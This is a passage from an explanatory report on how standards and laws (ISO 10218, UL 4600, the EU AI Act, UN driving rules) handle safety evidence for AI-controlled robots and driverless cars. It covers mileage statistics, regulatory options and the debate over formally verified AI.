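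Two voluntary documents help manufacturers write the safety case, and neither requires formal proof. UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists hazards and arguments that the case for a driverless product must address. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the AI components of road vehicles, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.

None of these rules covers pavement robots. The UN's expert groups concluded that delivery robots may need their own vehicle category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

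### Robots and general AI law

ISO 10218, the 2025 standard for industrial robots, concentrates on functions such as the emergency stop and the protective distance, and leaves the rest of the controller largely to the manufacturer. Many of these functions must reach performance level d, a reliability grade in the related standard ISO 13849-1 that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For conventional electronics, engineers calculate this from the known failure rates of switches and circuits, and from how many of them would have to fail together. They have no such failure rates for the neurons in a learned controller. The camera in an earlier example makes one excessive error per million frames at ten frames a second. If every such error were dangerous, it would exceed the limit by a factor of 36,000.

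Mobile robots are less well covered. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and that no ISO standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. ISO 25785-1, which is meant to fill that second gap, was listed by ISO in June 2026 as a committee draft, an intermediate stage. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from the robotics supplier Novanta, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in 2028. The standard will cover only industrial sites, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a kitchen.

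From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether a network with frozen weights counts as self-evolving. Manufacturers can avoid the question by giving the safety function to a conventional monitor and using the network for everything else, so they already have a legal incentive to choose that design.

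The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but none of them requires a proof. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but it is up to regulators or customers to require this. A draft companion from ISO/IEC defines one robustness property, stability, as the ability to give the same output under specified changes to the input. For camera images, stability covers only close copies of a known picture.

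### Duties after a software update

| Rule | What an update triggers |
|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | An analysis of which objectives the change affects, including changes of processor; the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically |
| FAA's first approvals | No updating in service: they are for networks that stay fixed after deployment |
| UN driving rules | Continued monitoring and reporting; thresholds for updates were still on the drafting group's work list in May 2026 |
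| EU Machinery Regulation | A new conformity assessment if an unforeseen change creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protective measures |
| EU AI Act | A new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the manufacturer described the change in advance and the first assessment covered it |

The two aviation entries come from Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the work list from GlobalAutoRegs. For cars, UN Regulation No. 156 also requires the manufacturer to work out whether an update affects anything in the vehicle's approval and, if so, to go back to the authority.

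In nearly all these cases, the manufacturer first judges whether a change matters. That is reasonable for a new map, but retrained weights are much harder to judge, because nobody can tell from the weights how the controller's behaviour has changed, and a problem may not show up in success rates, as with Amir and colleagues' robot. A verifier could make part of this judgement by checking whether the old proof still holds.

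### What event-free miles establish

Without a proof, a manufacturer can count harmful events in service. If they occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). For λ = 3/n this is e⁻³, or about 5%. So after n miles without an event we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n per mile.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death as evidence that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would kill about three people in that time.

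Even this shows only that the cars are no worse than the average driver, and that average includes drunk drivers. The UN's competent and careful driver is presumably better. If that driver had half as many deaths per mile, the requirement would double to 550 million miles. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

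Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. If each of its 4,000 cars now covers 150 miles a day (an assumption), the fleet adds 18 million miles a month, and its total has probably passed 275 million. But the formula assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The human average counts such deaths whoever is to blame, so a fair comparison must count them too. With one death the requirement rises to 435 million miles, and with two to 578 million. The comparison is also rough because the American average includes motorways and country roads, while these cars drive mostly in cities.

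Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so testing an injury rate takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock used 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, for which 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough. Driverless fleets passed that scale long ago, so the evidence about injuries is much better than the evidence about deaths. Inferring the death rate from the injury rate means assuming that a driverless car's crashes are deadly as often as a human driver's, which may not be true. A network that brakes well almost everywhere but fails to detect one kind of obstacle at full speed would have few crashes, but those crashes would be severe.

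### Do the miles carry over to a new release?

Suppose an authority counted only the miles driven with the current software. The table assumes 150 miles per car per day and no deaths.

| Evidence | Miles | Death rate ruled out with 95% confidence, per 100 million miles | Compared with 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 cars, one month | 18 million | 16.7 | 15 times |
| 20,000 cars, one month | 90 million | 3.3 | 3 times |
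| 4,000 cars, one year | 219 million | 1.4 | 1.3 times |
| 20,000 cars, one year | 1.1 billion | 0.27 | A quarter |

With monthly releases, even 20,000 cars couldn't show that the current software matches human drivers before the next version replaced it. That would take at least three months per release. A rise in injuries is easier to detect. At the human rate, 4,000 cars would have about 14 reported injuries in a month, so a release that had become that bad would be noticed.

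Requiring developers to rebuild their safety evidence from zero after each monthly update seems too strict. Most updates change little of the software's behaviour, and a developer can replay recorded drives through the new version to see where its decisions differ. A well-known weakness of replay is that recorded pedestrians don't react when the new version drives on instead of stopping. Still, a new release from a company with a long record has more evidence behind it than a newcomer's first release.

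We can make sense of this by applying the 3/n rule to releases. If a company has put out 60 versions and none was seriously worse than its predecessor, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its releases are seriously worse, as long as it keeps developing and testing them in the same way. The miles driven by older versions are then stronger evidence for the company's procedures than for its latest network, which is a good reason for the UN rules to make authorities audit those procedures. The 5% bound is still a weak guarantee for any single release, since a company releasing monthly at that rate would produce a bad version about every 20 months.

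The miles carry over even less well to a new place. Ten million miles in Phoenix are almost no evidence about snow in Denver.

### Four ways to write the rule

An authority could require a proof of the whole controller, a proof of only a small monitor, statistical evidence with reporting duties, or a safety case that combines these. The table applies each option to the six machines compared earlier. The entries are judgements based on what current verifiers can handle.

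| Machine | Whole controller | Monitor only | Statistics | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Robot behind a fence | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted, if the model is common | Admitted |
| Hospital corridor robot | Only with a laser scanner and a small network | Admitted | After about ten years with 100 robots | Admitted |
| Pavement delivery robot | Excluded | On pavements, not across roads | Large fleets only | Admitted on suitable routes |
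| Driverless taxi | Excluded | Excluded | Large fleets only | Admitted |
| Household humanoid | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Not yet |

**Proof of the whole controller.** This rule would keep every machine with an "unknown" result off the market, even a harmless one. As the second row shows, it would ban a robot behind a strong fence, which is about as safe as a robot can be, because its arm has too many state variables. This harms people who would have benefited from the machine, such as a pedestrian hit by a tired driver whom a driverless car would have replaced. They won't complain because they don't know the rule harmed them. The rule would also tempt manufacturers to narrow their safety claims until they can prove them. For example, a manufacturer could validly prove a robot safe among visitors who never exceed half a metre a second, but the proof wouldn't cover people walking at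 normal speed.

But this is the only one of the four rules that would force manufacturers to make their controllers easier to verify. Few companies will train for provability unless someone asks them to.

**Proof of a small monitor.** This rule requires proof only of the monitor, which works like the shields described earlier, so the network can be any size and change every night. ISO 10218 already requires something close to this for robots that work beside people. The rule fails for machines that can't stop safely or that need a large vision network to know where people are. A self-driving taxi needs such a network, and a humanoid has both problems.

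This caution means the operator loses time whenever the robot stops for someone who was never going to get in its way. The remaining risk falls on people who don't fit the assumptions, such as a running child or a patient whose drip stand the scanner misses. A collision monitor also doesn't prevent a robot from taking the wrong medicine to the wrong bed.

A rule based on statistics and reporting duties does not depend on network size or the number of state variables, so it avoids every computational limit in verification. It is limited by fleet size and time. For the corridor robot, showing less than one dangerous failure per million hours takes 3 million hours without such a failure. A hundred robots working eight hours a day need about ten years. A start-up with five robots would need two centuries, so the rule would in effect bar newcomers. For a humanoid that tidies kitchens, there is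 also no human accident rate to compare with.

The public is exposed to a faulty update while evidence of the fault accumulates. If an update made the taxis ten times as deadly as the average driver, a fleet of 4,000 cars would have about two fatal accidents in the first month. The reporting duty would lead somebody to stop the fleet only after those accidents.

A developer can combine a proof with testing to bound the rate of harm. Suppose a proof shows that the corridor robot can't hit anyone as long as everyone stays within the assumed speed and the scanner within its assumed error. Harm then requires a broken assumption followed by a harmful collision, and the developer can test for each separately. If no assumption is broken in 3,000 hours, which a hundred robots can collect in under four days, then assumptions break at most once per thousand hours. If 3,000 staged violations, with dummies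 moving too fast or a partly covered scanner, cause no harmful collision, then the chance of harm per violation is at most one in a thousand. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so multiplying them gives at most one harmful event per million hours with at least 90% confidence.

A proof of part of the system can therefore reduce the statistical burden about a thousandfold, but the staged violations have to resemble real ones, and a dummy on a rail is a poor substitute for a toddler. In a busy corridor, somebody will also walk faster than 1.6 metres a second within the first hour, so the developer will have to assume a higher speed and accept a slower robot.

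The same reasoning suggests that requiring reports of broken assumptions would be better than the usual duty to report injuries. A robot's scanner can log every person who moves faster than the proof assumes, and this happens far more often than injuries. An authority that received those counts could learn that the proof's assumptions no longer held at a site before anyone was hurt.

The weakness of a combined safety case, which the other rules don't share, is that the manufacturer writes the argument and chooses the evidence. The authority therefore needs staff who can judge whether a long argument is also a strong one. If they wrongly accept a weak argument, people can be hurt without any explicit limit having been broken, so it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is a first attempt to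 get authorities to interpret the UN requirements consistently.

### The argument over demanding proofs

Some researchers think the law should go further. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with three things:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
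- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model

For the corridor robot, these are f with W, the property P, and any of the tools described earlier. The guarantee may also be an upper bound on the probability of harm. The paper's reasons for this approach are that tests give little evidence about situations nobody tried, and that builders in other safety-critical engineering have to show that a design is safe before people rely on it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded a similar programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple initially directed.

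Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that for a physical system the best we can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation of it over a short time. He argues that the threats people worry about most involve things too complex to model, such as human bodies, and that we may be unable to measure their state precisely enough for a model to be useful. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time.

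The two sides are closer on the first point than they sound. Dalrymple and colleagues claim a guarantee relative to a world model, and Dickson says a proof can give that kind of guarantee. They disagree about whether a model can be simple enough to verify and still contain everything the real machine will meet.

Exhaustive verification can keep pace with deployment for braking. The proof requires the brakes to slow the robot by at least 0.8 metres per second squared, which a technician can check with a tape measure, so it doesn't need to model the physics of rubber on a wet floor. Because a verifier works with bounds, imprecise measurements make the robot slower but don't invalidate the proof. A barrier certificate holds for as long as the brakes meet the requirement, so the guarantee doesn't have to be limited to a short period. Dickson's objection seems to me too strong here, because it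 would also apply to most of mechanical engineering.

If the verifier assumes a visitor might do anything a person can do, the robot has to stop moving, and a tighter bound relies on a guess about what the visitor will do. Household chores also have no specification for the verifier to check against.

His doubt that AI would help has proved only partly right. Vibecheck and Murray's proofs are progress in formal reasoning about symbols, but not in checking the assumptions about the world.

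An authority could make a more modest demand that neither side has much reason to oppose. It could require the manufacturer to run a verifier on stated properties and publish every answer, including "unknown", without making approval depend on a complete set of proofs. Even a failed proof can be worth publishing, as Bak and Tran showed when they found near-collisions.
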